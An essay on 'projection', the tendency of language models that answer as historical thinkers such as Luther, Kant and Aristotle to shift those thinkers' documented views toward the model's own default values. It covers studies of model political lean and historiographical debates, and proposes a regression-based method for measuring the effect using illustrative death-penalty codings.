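# Language models projecting their own default values onto historical figures

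## How a language model comes to speak for a dead thinker

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can answer questions in the name of a historical person. On 31 October 2023, Reformation Day, the Evangelical Church in the Rhineland let the public try this with Martin Luther. An animated Luther took viewers' questions in a digital church on YouTube, and ChatGPT wrote his replies. One viewer asked why he had been so anti-Jewish. *Martin Luther resurrected by AI*, an article in the online religion magazine Ship of Fools, gives the reply in English. The avatar said that anti-Semitic views "were expressed" in his later writings and added, "I deeply regret that these views were not in accordance with the Christian faith".

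The historical Luther expressed no such regret. In *On the Jews and Their Lies* (1543) he urged rulers to burn synagogues and tear down Jewish houses, and gave Christian reasons for it. He was still preaching against the Jews days before his death in 1546. The avatar's answer is roughly what a Protestant pastor today would say about Luther, put into the first person.

A language model is a simulated thinker when it answers as a named historical person or states what that person would say. Its errors can include invented quotations and projection, which is the error in the Luther answer. Projection is a shift in the simulated thinker's answers from the person's documented position toward the model's default values. The documented position is what the person's own dated writings, speeches or acts show they held. The default values are the moral and political positions the model expresses or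 favours when nobody has assigned it a role. If the same model projects onto Luther, Kant and Nietzsche, who agreed on very little in ethics, its versions of all three may give much the same advice.

The Luther avatar's regret could have come from its instructions, from human filtering or from the model. When the World Council of Churches announced the event, it explained that ChatGPT was to answer in the style of a 21st-century Luther, and that people were filtering its replies by hand before the avatar spoke them. According to FAU's poster, *Luther kehrt als Avatar zurück* (2024), theologians at Erlangen held a workshop a year later on whether the avatar was historically apt or "weichgespült" (softened). Futurism quotes a more blatant case, in which a simulated Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, says, "No, I do not support slavery."

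Simulated thinkers already have several kinds of audience. Kuch's *„Gespräche“ mit Luther?*, a worksheet for German history teachers, counts more than 30 tools for chatting with historical people, including Joseph Goebbels and Hitler. Novak's *President Trump Chats With AI Teddy Roosevelt About the Panama Canal* (2026) describes a museum exhibit in North Dakota where visitors press a button and talk to Roosevelt. The University of Groningen (2026) offers historians and the public FoundersChat, which draws on a US National Archives database. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that some behavioural scientists hope models will reproduce the mentality of past populations. Simulated figures may also come to give moral advice, as the makers of the Luther avatar have imagined a Jesus on the phone whom people could ask what he would do. In NHPR's *WMass AI company uses digital replicas of historical figures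 to highlight America250* (2026), Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association warns that an AI Jefferson will always have "a little bit of 2026 in there". Gillis attributes this to the makers, who live in the present, but the way a model produces a reply can also introduce present-day influences.

### What happens after "answer as Kant"

Suppose a user asks a language model to answer as Immanuel Kant and say whether the user may lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Kant discussed this case in a 1797 essay and answered no.

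The simulated Kant's answer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until it is good at guessing the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A base model has no settled habit of answering questions, so it continues the opening of a conversation with Kant with whatever might plausibly come next, such as a passage in Kant's manner, a student's summary or another exam question. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a guide for psychologists, describes a role prompt as drawing on statistical patterns that link wording to social roles and cultural contexts. It adds that online text over-represents recent periods. A model therefore learns about Kant partly from people who wrote about him long afterwards.

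Most users only encounter language models as assistants, which developers make from base models by post-training, meaning all the training that comes after text prediction. In one part of post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers. Another part, preference training, rewards the answers that human or model raters prefer. In the common version, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model's weights so that it produces answers the second scores highly. The raters live in the present and judge whether an answer is good for an assistant to give, rather than whether it imitates an eighteenth-century Prussian thinker well.

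The role instruction comes last, and it is only more text. The software places it in front of the question, either in the user's own message or in a hidden opening message from whoever built the app. It changes none of the weights, and the model has no separate Kant in storage that the instruction could switch on. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one more or less at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. For a reply made of tokens w1, w2, w3 and so on:

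P(reply) = p(w1 | c) × p(w2 | c, w1) × p(w3 | c, w1, w2) × …

Here c is the context, meaning the role instruction and the question. Kant's name affects the output only through c, where it makes text by and about Kant more likely. Post-training changes the function p itself, making the sort of answer that raters liked more likely, and p is the same whether the model is playing Kant, Nietzsche or no one. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

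Whether a model gives the thinker's view or its own default probably varies with the question. Kant's refusal to lie to the murderer is famous, so a model playing him will probably reproduce it. His view of women's citizenship is less well known. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he counted all women among the "passive" citizens, who have no vote. An assistant would not say this in its own voice, so what the model learned about Kant and its training as an assistant may favour different answers. The first words of the reply also matter, because every later token depends on them. If the reply opens with an expression of regret, it is unlikely to go on to defend the documented position.

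### Where an assistant leans when it has no role

A model can project a political lean onto a dead thinker only if it has one by default. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) offers recent evidence that models do. The study collected 1,600 responses from leading models to 200 prompts from Reddit users, and 7,434 people gave them 208,152 ratings, about 130 per response. A response counts as leaning liberal if people on the liberal side approve of it more than people on the conservative side do. By this measure, the default responses of every model except Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, leaned liberal on average. Grok's lean changed direction from issue to issue, and on a few issues most of the models' default responses leaned conservative.

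An advantage of this method is that it judges the text people actually receive. The more common method is to give the model a questionnaire written for humans and score its answers as if they were a person's. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) did this with six models. On the 62-item Political Compass Test, they averaged between −0.42 (Llama 4 Maverick) and −1.23 (DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on a scale from −2 to +2, where negative means left. On a Pew Research Center questionnaire, they scored between −0.18 and −0.70. The researchers also compared each model's spread of answers with those of real Democratic and Republican survey respondents by computing how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one spread into the other. All three methods showed a left lean. The scores also shifted when the prompt hinted at who was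 asking, so a single questionnaire score is less reliable than its decimals suggest.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) runs models through 20 scenarios, each with four stages of conversation, instead of using tick-box questions. On a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the researchers could not distinguish the average from zero. No model's score moved by more than 8.5 points from the first stage to the last.

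A simulated philosopher has to talk about ethics as well as politics. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight assistants seven questions about their own ethics, then gave them five classic dilemmas, including the runaway trolley and the man who must steal a drug to save his wife. The models differed in how willing they were to choose and in how they weighed rules against outcomes, but their judgments broadly converged on fairness, minimising harm and qualifying everything by context. These shared defaults are an unpromising starting point for simulating Luther on obedience or Nietzsche on pity.

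In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) gave models a questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, then compared their answers with those of human liberals and conservatives. The models differed from both groups, in no consistent direction. Calling an assistant "liberal" therefore probably describes which people tend to approve of its answers, and doesn't imply that its moral priorities match those of a liberal person. These measurements also apply to particular versions of the models, and Neuman and colleagues point out that a product can change while keeping the same name.

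### Two meanings of "default"

The word "default" can mean the answer a model gives unprompted. It can also mean the answer a model endorses when it has to choose, or describes as good. The definition of default values above covers both, and the two answers can differ.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) bears on the unprompted kind. It had six models write about 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign, each put neutrally. Most of GPT's texts were balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the issues, while most of Grok's were supportive on 50. Supportive means agreeing with the proposition as worded, and the propositions pointed in different political directions, so these counts don't measure left-right bias. Yet GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored below −1 on the Political Compass Test. The two studies differ in country and method, but their results are compatible, since a model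 that writes even-handed essays when free to do so can still choose the progressive option when a questionnaire forces a choice.

A model's political leaning can differ even between two tests that force it to choose. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models leaned left on Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with politicians. But when the same models voted on 48 actual Swiss referendums, most of them agreed most often with two parties of the centre and centre-right. The models also gave similar answers to one another. On Smartvote, 19 flagship models agreed with each other 92.3% of the time on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians within a single party. This suggests that a simulated Kant's politics may not change much from one company's model to another's.

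The two kinds of default would look different in simulated thinkers. A Kant who sets out considerations on both sides and declines to rule on the lie has moved toward the answer the model gives unprompted, while the repentant Luther has moved toward the commendable answer. Anyone testing for projection has to choose which default to compare against, because a simulated thinker can move toward one and away from the other.

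### Four things a user may be asking for

Whether an answer counts as projection at all depends on the request. With Kant and lying, a user could ask a model to do any of these:

- Play the person: "You are Kant. May I lie to the murderer?"
- Report the person's view: "What did Kant hold about lying to a murderer?"
- Apply the view to a modern question: "What does Kant's ethics imply for undercover police?"
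- Say what the person would think after reflection: "What would Kant say about lying if he had read two centuries of objections?"

In his 1797 essay, Kant forbids the lie, so an answer that permits it is wrong whether the model is playing Kant or reporting his view. A model reporting the view can state it accurately and then add that most philosophers reject it. But if a model playing Kant rejects the view, it misrepresents him. An assistant's habit of adding disapproving remarks therefore does the most damage when the assistant is asked to play Kant.

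No document settles what Kant would say about undercover police, so a model has to reason from premises he held, and his readers disagree about what follows from them. Christine Korsgaard, a Kant scholar, argued in 1986 that Kant's test of universal law permits the lie to the murderer, whatever Kant himself thought. A model that lets the undercover officer lie may be following a respectable reading of Kant, or it may be giving its default answer in his vocabulary. A reader can sometimes tell which from the model's reasoning, but not from its conclusion alone.

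Asking what Kant would think after reflection goes further, because it allows that he might have changed his mind. An answer that agrees with present-day values therefore isn't necessarily wrong. But the historical record also constrains the model's default values least on this kind of request, and users who get an answer they like have almost nothing to check it against.

Real uses mix these requests. The viewer who asked Luther why he had been so anti-Jewish wanted the man of the 1540s to explain himself, while the organisers had told ChatGPT to be a Luther of the 21st century. Perhaps a Luther who knew the five centuries since would regret what he wrote, but the viewer had asked for his reasons, and the answer contained none of them.

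## When agreement among simulated thinkers is a mistake

Thinkers from opposed traditions sometimes agreed. In 1793 Jeremy Bentham, who judged policies by their effect on happiness, urged the French to give up their colonies. Two years later Kant, who rejected that way of judging, condemned European conquest overseas as a violation of right. So a model is correct if it portrays both men as opposing colonial conquest. But it is wrong if it portrays Aristotle as condemning slavery, because he defended slavery in the *Politics*.

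Someone has to check each simulated thinker's answer separately, because counting how many agree does not show which answers are wrong. How to check an answer depends on whether the thinker addressed the question, never encountered it, or is imagined to have reflected further on it.

### Aristotle on slavery

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether anyone is a slave by nature or whether all slavery violates nature. He answers that some people are natural slaves. He starts from the claim that in any whole made of parts, one part rules and another obeys, as the soul rules the body. He then says that some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, and that bodily work is the best they can do. They can follow reasoning but have no reason of their own. Aristotle concludes that slavery is "both expedient and right" for such people.

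Aristotle reports that some people thought slavery unjust because only law makes one man a slave and another free. We therefore can't defend a simulated Aristotle who opposes slavery by saying that nobody had yet raised the question. He also conceded to the critics that capture in war doesn't justify enslaving someone if the war was unjust or the captive is not a slave by nature, so a model that has him approve of every enslavement is wrong too.

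A reader can still derive an argument for abolition from Aristotle. He held that only people without reason of their own are natural slaves, and the modern finding is that no human population lacks reason. Together, these imply that there are no natural slaves and that all actual slavery rests on law and force, which he didn't think were enough to make it just. This is a defensible account of what his theory implies given what people know now, but it would be a false report of what he held. It is also a shaky prediction of what he would have concluded from the modern finding, since he admitted that nature often fails to match bodies to souls as it intends and kept his theory anyway.

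The argument also leaves most of Aristotle's outlook in place, including his claim that men are by nature superior to women. A simulated Aristotle who condemns slavery because all people have equal dignity reaches the same conclusion from a premise the real Aristotle didn't hold.

Aristotle remarks that masters would not want slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Machines now do weave, but his remark implies only that masters would stop needing slaves, not that slavery would become unjust. He also says that a shuttle is a tool for making things, whereas a slave helps the master to live, so automatic looms would not obviously free the household slave.

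### Kant on race, before and after 1795

Kant's position on race may depend on the year. In a 1788 essay he wrote that people from Africa and India lack a drive to activity, placed Native Americans below every other race, and cited a pro-slavery text with approval. Kleingeld (2007) argues in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race* that Kant abandoned this ranking in the 1790s. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he accuses European powers of counting the inhabitants of other continents as nothing, and calls slavery on the Sugar Islands gruesome. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he rejects the argument that colonisers may take land because they bring civilisation. The ranking is also absent from the *Anthropology* he published in 1798. Kleingeld (2024) lists lectures from 1793–94 in *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship* that still contained the ranking, which would put the change within about two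 years.

Lu-Adler (2022), in *Kant and Slavery*, denies that Kant ever became a racial egalitarian. She argues that the passages on slavery in the *Metaphysics of Morals* mostly concern people who sign away their freedom by contract or lose it as a punishment, neither of which describes the enslavement of Africans. On her reading, Kant came to criticise the slave trade because it fed conflict among European states and so endangered peace. She also points out that Kant's 1788 essay was still being reprinted in 1799 with its racist passages intact.

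Kleingeld replies that Kant rarely announced a change of mind. She adds that his earlier defence of colonial rule had rested on the claim that other races could not govern themselves, and that he later imagined all the peoples of the earth living in peace under shared laws. This makes it likely that he dropped his ranking of races, but this is an inference. Both scholars accept that he came to criticise colonialism and never explicitly renounced the ranking.

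For a simulated Kant, the consequences are fairly precise:

- If the prompt sets the date at 1788, a Kant who condemns the slave trade is projecting.
- At 1797, a Kant who condemns colonial conquest has the texts behind him, while one who says that all races have equal abilities depends on Kleingeld's inference.
- A Kant who apologises for the 1788 essay has no support at any date.

If the prompt gives no date, a model can present Kant's views from whichever period best matches its default values and still cite a real text for every sentence.

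Deducing a position from a thinker's principles can also go wrong. In 1785 Kant wrote that no one may use another human being merely as a means. Slavery does that, so a model might conclude that the Kant of 1785 opposed it. Kleingeld warns against this inference, because Kant endorsed race-based slavery in lectures from around the same time. He contradicted himself, and a faithful simulation has to preserve the contradiction. The philosopher Charles Mills doubts that there was a contradiction. He argues that Kant meant only whites by "persons", in which case the principle never covered enslaved Africans. Kleingeld answers that Mills reads a modern idea of personhood into Kant, who counted every human being as a person because every human being has reason.

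### Questions the thinker never met

No text contains Luther's opinion of social media. Historians of ideas have long argued about how far anyone may go in supplying such opinions. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, proposed that we cannot credit a person with having meant something if that person could never have come to accept it as a correct description of what they meant. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer whom later scholars credited with the doctrine of the separation of powers. The debates that produced this doctrine began long after Marsilius died, so he could not have intended to contribute to it.

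The more the dead thinker may be taught first, the less this test excludes. With unlimited teaching, Marsilius could learn about the separation of powers and perhaps agree that he had been close to it. Skinner rules this out by requiring that the description use terms available to the person at the time. This requirement allows a model to explain to Kant what an undercover officer is and apply his views on lying, but it does not allow a model to present Aristotle's remark about shuttles as an early argument for a society without work, because Aristotle had no such proposal in mind.

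Skinner also denied that there are perennial problems that thinkers of every age have tried to solve. If he is right, some agreement between simulated thinkers is only verbal. A simulated Luther and a simulated Kant might both advise a user to follow his conscience, and each could cite a text. But Luther told the Diet of Worms in 1521 that his conscience was captive to the word of God, while Kant described conscience as a court inside a person's own mind. The two would probably disagree about whether the user should obey a scripture that offends his reason. Asking a follow-up question like this can help the user tell whether the simulated thinkers agree or are only using the same words.

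*More Theses on the Philosophy of History*, an essay on John Keane's website, objects that Skinner's approach covers only what the writer meant, although language can carry meanings its user didn't intend. The objection is fair, but it concerns a different request. Someone who asks what Kant's ethics implies for undercover police wants to know what follows from the theory, which may include conclusions Kant never considered.

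In *The Historiography of Philosophy*, the American philosopher Richard Rorty (1984) contrasted historical reconstruction, which sets out a past thinker's views in the terms of the thinker's own time, with rational reconstruction, which treats the thinker as a colleague in a present-day argument. He thought philosophers needed to do both. He compared rational reconstruction with the history of science, where nobody objects to saying that Aristotle had a false model of the heavens. By the same reasoning, Rorty was willing to say that Aristotle didn't know there are no real essences, and that Leibniz didn't know God doesn't exist.

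In a rational reconstruction, the corrections come from whoever is doing the reconstructing. A Catholic philosopher would correct Leibniz differently than these examples do, and so would end up with a different Leibniz. When a language model does the reconstructing, the corrections are likely to come from its default values. If the model speaks in the first person as Leibniz, the user can't tell which views are his and which are corrections.

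### How charitable reading pulls thinkers together

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, gave a reason to think that interpreters can't entirely avoid attributing their own beliefs to others. Someone hearing a language for the first time can't learn what a speaker's words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or learn what the speaker believes without knowing what the words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, his solution is the principle of charity, which is to interpret speakers as holding beliefs that the interpreter considers true, wherever this is plausible. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, the listener should suspect that the friend uses the word differently before concluding that he can't see the mast.

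A reader can also apply the principle of charity to moral views, interpreting each thinker so as to agree with him as much as possible. When Aristotle writes that slavery is right for some people, a charitable reader who is sure that slavery is wrong will look for another meaning, and might decide that he was being ironic or only describing Athens. The same reader can do this for Luther and Nietzsche. If the reader moves every thinker a third of the way toward the reader's own opinions, the gap between any two of them also shrinks by a third. The thinkers' views, as interpreted, then converge even though the reader never compared them with one another.

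Human scholars have also projected their own values onto historical figures. *Will the real Kant please stand up*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, criticizes most commentators on Locke for assuming that he was really a benign, farsighted liberal, despite the side of him they would rather not face.

Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter assumes agreement with a speaker on most ordinary beliefs, and he thought such agreement made real disagreements intelligible. The principle doesn't justify giving a historical figure the model's default values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any particular attribution can turn out to be wrong. Aristotle's readers can recognise that he is defending slavery because they share thousands of beliefs with him about weaving shuttles, households and prisoners of war.

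Philosophers have also proposed a principle of humanity, under which the interpreter tries to maximise intelligibility instead of truth, according to notes from Lander University. This principle suits historical figures better, because a reader can understand why an Athenian slave owner could find natural slavery plausible without attributing modern views to him.

We don't know whether language models do anything like charitable interpretation, but a user can ask for it. To present the most reasonable version of Nietzsche, a model needs some standard of reasonableness. If the user doesn't supply one, the model will likely use its own default values.

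### Whether reflection would bring the thinkers together

Some philosophers believe that people who reasoned well enough would come to agree in ethics. If reflective convergence is true, a model that makes Kant, Luther and Nietzsche agree might be giving a forecast of where their thinking would have ended. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith gave one version of the argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In outline:

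1. A person has a reason to do something if they would want it done were they fully rational.
2. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates well, which includes fitting their desires into a coherent whole.
3. Claims about reasons are not relative to the speaker. When two people argue over whether there is a reason to free a slave, they are arguing about the same thing.
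4. So if there are such reasons, all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.
5. Moral argument has already helped to end deep disagreements, including the one over slavery, which gives some ground for expecting agreement to grow.

The fourth step is conditional, and Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts of the kind he describes. The history in the fifth step has to make convergence believable, but it is weaker support than it looks. Wars and laws also helped to end slavery, so the change in opinion doesn't show how much argument can do alone.

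Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *On What Matters* (2011) without tying reasons to desires. He claimed that people would have very similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories, one of them Kant's, support the same principles.

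Nietzsche is a hard case for this claim because he attacked pity and praised suffering. Parfit devoted a chapter to him and argued that the disagreement is shallower than it seems, partly because of distortions in Nietzsche's thinking. But in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche gave his own account of distortion, which traced the morality of compassion to the resentment of the weak. Each could dismiss the other's view as distorted, so a judge would need to know already which values were distorted to decide between them.

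Bernard Williams objected to the idea that good reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusions. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. If Nietzsche starts with no concern for the weak, correcting his facts and logic may never produce it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams added that even if people did come to agree in ethics, the explanation would differ from the one available in science, where investigators can agree because the world is as they describe it. Agreement among simulated thinkers also needs an explanation, and it could come from their shared training process.

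Sharon Street also challenges convergence. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) she argued that natural selection shaped people's basic values, so agreement among humans may reflect their shared ancestry. In a later paper she argues that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing people above everything else and makes no mistake of fact or logic. Smith and Parfit would deny that such a person is fully rational. Street's example shows at most that agreement isn't guaranteed for every possible reasoner. Kant and Nietzsche, two Europeans with much in common, might still have moved closer to agreement.

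### Why today's default is an unlikely meeting point

Smith and Parfit make claims about people with full information and no distorting influences. Even if those claims are true, historical figures would not necessarily agree with a 2026 chatbot. A chatbot's default values depend partly on the raters in preference training, and those raters don't meet Parfit's conditions.

Default values also vary by model and by test, so simulated thinkers have no single default to converge on. When models do agree, their agreement is poor evidence that each found the truth independently, because their makers trained them on overlapping text using similar methods.

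The same argument could also have supported slavery. A model trained on educated opinion in Athens in Aristotle's lifetime would have accepted slavery by default, and its users could have reasoned that every wise person would accept it after enough reflection.

Good reflection probably does lead to today's default view of slavery, and a model can support that claim with the arguments against slavery and the evidence about human abilities. But it has no comparable grounds for claiming that Kant would have come to share its view on questions where informed people still disagree, such as how much immigration a country should allow.

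For this reason, a model that extends a thinker's views has to lay out the reasoning from the thinker's own premises. In the case of Kant and the undercover officer, one simulated Kant forbids the deception because his 1797 essay makes truthfulness a duty owed to everyone. A second permits it because undercover policing works even though criminals know it exists, so the practice could become a universal law without defeating itself. This resembles Korsgaard's argument about the murderer at the door. A third permits it because public safety outweighs honesty when there is proper oversight. The second and third give the same verdict, so readers can recognize the third as projection only from its reasoning, which weighs consequences in a way that the 1797 essay rules out.

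A model can invent the reasoning it gives after settling on a conclusion, so that reasoning is poor evidence of how the model reached the conclusion. The user can still look up the premises and check the steps.

### Telling extrapolation from projection

The following criteria are a proposal based on these arguments, and nobody has tested them on models yet. The better an extrapolation meets them, the more defensible it is.

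- If the thinker addressed the question, the answer agrees with what they wrote by the date in question. A claimed change of mind needs a later text.
- The thinker held the starting premises, and the model can point to where. It includes the premises that count against its conclusion, such as Aristotle's claim that some people lack reason of their own.
- The model declares everything it adds. New facts are usually acceptable. A new moral premise, such as equal dignity for Aristotle, turns the answer into someone else's.
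- The thinker could have recognised the account of their own views in terms available at the time, even if the modern case needed explaining.
- The argument depends on this thinker. If the same paragraph would serve equally well with Nietzsche's name in place of Kant's, it probably owes little to either.
- Where competent readers derive different answers from the same premises, the model reports the disagreement or gives its answer as one reading.
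- The method sometimes produces conclusions that the model's default values oppose. In 1797 Kant wrote that a people about to dissolve its state should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. A simulated Kant who opposes the death penalty today therefore has to say which of his premises has changed.

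## How to measure the pull toward a model's default values

A simulated Kant who hesitates over executing murderers contradicts the *Metaphysics of Morals*, but one wrong answer doesn't show that the model moves every thinker toward its own view, or how far. To measure that, a researcher needs three numbers for each thinker and question: the thinker's documented historical position (h), the model's default answer when it isn't playing a role (d), and the simulated thinker's answer (s).

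No published study appears to have collected all three for named thinkers from opposed traditions. *When Prompting Fails to Sway* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) collected d and s by giving seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two questionnaires about morals and values. The models answered without a persona and as 200 invented people with randomly assigned ages, religions, occupations and countries. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option. But invented people have no documented positions, so we can't tell how much their answers should have differed. For example, one item concerns hurting a defenceless animal, which most real people also condemn.

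*Chronologic* checks answers against period texts, but it mostly asks models to write as a type of person, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and it leaves out well-known authors. *Justice After Identity* (2026) proposes giving the same moral dilemmas to living people and to models with matching identities. For dead thinkers, dated texts must replace living respondents. In the following example, the texts are real, but the model's answers are made up to show the arithmetic.

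### Five thinkers on the death penalty

Coders place each thinker on a scale from −1 (a state should retain the death penalty for murder) to +1 (a state should abolish it). They should agree beforehand on what the points in between mean. Here −0.5 means keeping the penalty only for the worst murders, and +0.5 means abolishing it with an exception that could cover some murders. The codings below are illustrative, and other readers could defend different ones.

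Kant gets a score of −1 because he supported the death penalty for murder. Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* reprints the 1797 passage in which Kant writes that a murderer "must die" and that no substitute will satisfy justice. Ataner writes in *Kant on Capital Punishment and Suicide* that Kant upholds the penalty "ardently".

Joseph de Maistre, a Savoyard writer who defended monarchy and Church after the French Revolution, also gets −1, but the evidence is weaker. The quotation website Quotewise attributes to him the claim that all power rests on the executioner and that society would disappear without him. This comes from a fictional dialogue, so a coder would have to check the original to see who is speaking and whether Maistre agrees with the speaker. The claim is also about executions in general, not only those for murder.

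John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, gets −0.5 for a speech in Parliament in 1868. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he opposed an amendment to abolish the death penalty. He defended capital punishment only for aggravated murder, when the evidence was conclusive and nothing suggested that the crime was out of character. He also accepted that Parliament might have to give it up if juries stopped convicting murderers, though he said this would be a "fatal victory" for the reformers.

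Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese reformer, is harder to place. In an older English translation of *Of Crimes and Punishments*, he opposes the death penalty except for a prisoner whose power and connections still endanger the nation. That exception doesn't cover ordinary murder, so a coder using this translation should give him +1. But *Limiting the Death Penalty*, an article on Beccaria's style, quotes a translation with a second exception, for cases where death is "the only brake to deter others". This exception could cover murder, so it is the better reason to give him +0.5. Beccaria then argues that penal servitude for life deters people more than death does, so a coder might still decide that the second exception never applies.

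Bentham gets +1 only for his position late in life. Bedau (1983), in *Bentham's Utilitarian Critique of the Death Penalty*, quotes an 1831 essay in which Bentham calls for abolition with no exception for future offences. In 1775, Bentham had reluctantly conceded that a legislature determined to keep the penalty should reserve it for aggravated murders and similarly shocking crimes. Bedau considers Mill's position in 1868 very close to Bentham's in 1775.

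A thinker's reputation can't replace a dated text as evidence of their views. In the same debate as Mill, a member named Gregory listed Bentham among the authorities for keeping the death penalty, even though Bentham had called for its abolition 37 years earlier.

### Asking the model

To record d, the researcher asks the model the question without assigning it a role. The wording and format have to match those used for the simulated thinkers, since a model's default can change with the format. To record s, the researcher adds the role and the date of the text, such as Bentham in 1831.

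Each question needs to be asked many times because a model has a spread of positions rather than a single one. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which tested how well people could predict the moral verdicts of a time-locked model (one trained only on text from before a chosen date, here 1930), sampled each item repeatedly for this reason. The researchers then kept only completions that met conditions such as being concise and guessable. Those conditions suit a guessing task, but measuring projection requires keeping the rambling and surprising answers too.

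The researcher should also report the whole spread of answers. A simulated Kant with an average of −0.1 might be undecided every time, or he might demand execution in 55% of replies and abolition in the other 45%.

### Fitting the line

The researcher plots each thinker as a point, with h on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical axis, and fits a straight line through the points:

s = a + b·h

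The slope b is the share of the difference between two thinkers that the simulation preserves. If b is 1 and a is 0, the simulated thinkers match the record on average. A slope below 1 means convergence, and a slope of 0 means the fitted answer is the same for everyone. A slope above 1 means caricature, because the simulated thinkers differ more than the real ones did.

To see where the answers are moving, the researcher looks for the position that the model would reproduce unchanged. Setting s equal to h gives:

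h = a + b·h, so h = a/(1 − b)

This is the fixed point. When b is between 0 and 1, the line moves thinkers on both sides closer to it. If the cause is projection, the fixed point should be near d. Suppose the model mixes the documented position with its default and gives the default a weight of w:

s = (1 − w)·h + w·d

Then b = 1 − w and a = w·d, so a/(1 − b) = d.

In the example, let the model's default be d = 0.8, and let the line have a = 0.4 and b = 0.5.

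| Thinker | Date of text | Documented position (h) | Simulated answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | 1797 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Maistre | 1821 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Mill | 1868 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| Beccaria | 1764 | +0.5 | 0.65 |
| Bentham | 1831 | +1 | 0.9 |

Kant and Bentham were 2 points apart and are now 1 point apart. The fixed point is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the same as the default. Kant is now nearly undecided, and Mill leans slightly toward abolition. Bentham has moved slightly away from abolition, from 1 to 0.9, because his original score was above the default.

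The fixed point also helps rule out a simpler explanation, that the model makes everyone more abolitionist by the same amount. Suppose it adds 0.4 to every position but can't go above +1. Beccaria then reaches 0.9 and Bentham stays at 1, so the gap between Bentham and the others shrinks and the fitted slope is 0.85. But the fixed point is 2, which is off the scale. Without the upper limit, the slope would be exactly 1 and there would be no fixed point. Kant and Mill would still have moved toward the default, so projection can occur without convergence.

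When b is close to 1, the fixed point is unreliable because the formula divides by a small number. At b = 0.95, raising a from 0.04 to 0.06 moves the fixed point from 0.8 to 1.2.

The ends of the scale also limit how much caricature this panel can detect. Kant and Maistre are already at −1 and Bentham at +1. Even if the model pushed Mill to −1 and Beccaria to +1, the slope would reach only 1.15. A study of caricature would need more thinkers with moderate positions.

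### How coding errors imitate convergence

Suppose the coders use Bentham's 1775 text and give him −0.5, the same score as Mill, while the model plays the Bentham of 1831. The slope happens to stay at 0.5, but the fixed point moves from 0.8 to 1.1. If they instead use the older translation of Beccaria and give him +1, the slope falls to 0.43 and the fixed point to 0.61. The simulated answers are the same in both cases. With so few thinkers, one disputed reading can change the result, so a study should report the line under each reasonable coding.

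Random errors have a more predictable effect. Imagine a model that simulates everyone perfectly, and coders who place some thinkers too high and others too low. The errors spread the coded positions more widely than the true ones. A thinker coded at an extreme is more likely than others to be there partly by mistake, so the accurate simulation looks too moderate by comparison. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true positions, the expected slope is:

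b = variance of the true positions / variance of the coded positions

The slope is below 1 whenever there are errors. The fitted line passes through the average of h and the average of s, which are equal here because the simulation is accurate and the errors cancel. The fixed point is therefore the panel's mean, which is −0.2 for these five thinkers. Errors large enough to halve the slope would give a = −0.1 and b = 0.5, so the fixed point would be a/(1 − b) = −0.1/0.5 = −0.2. The slope is the same as under projection toward 0.8, but the fixed point is one point lower.

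This is why the panel's mean has to be far from the default. A panel of only Beccaria and Bentham has a mean of 0.75, so coding errors and projection would explain a fixed point near 0.8 about equally well.

Real studies would probably have both a pull toward the default and random coding error. Suppose the model moves everyone halfway to 0.8, and the coders are typically off by about 0.36, which is less than the distance between Kant and Mill. The expected slope is then 0.4 and the fixed point is about 0.63, between the default and the panel's mean. If two people coded every text independently, the researcher could estimate the random error and use it to correct the slope. This would not reveal a mistake that both coders make, such as trusting the same incomplete translation.

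A model that knows little about Maistre may also fall back on a generic conservative or a generic philosopher. If it does this for many thinkers, the slope will fall and the fixed point will be wherever the generic figure stands. Repeating the test with questions or models that have a different d can help separate this from projection. Under projection, the fixed point should move with d, while coding errors would keep pulling it toward the panel's mean. The repeated test needs models or questions with clearly different defaults, but leading models often have similar ones.

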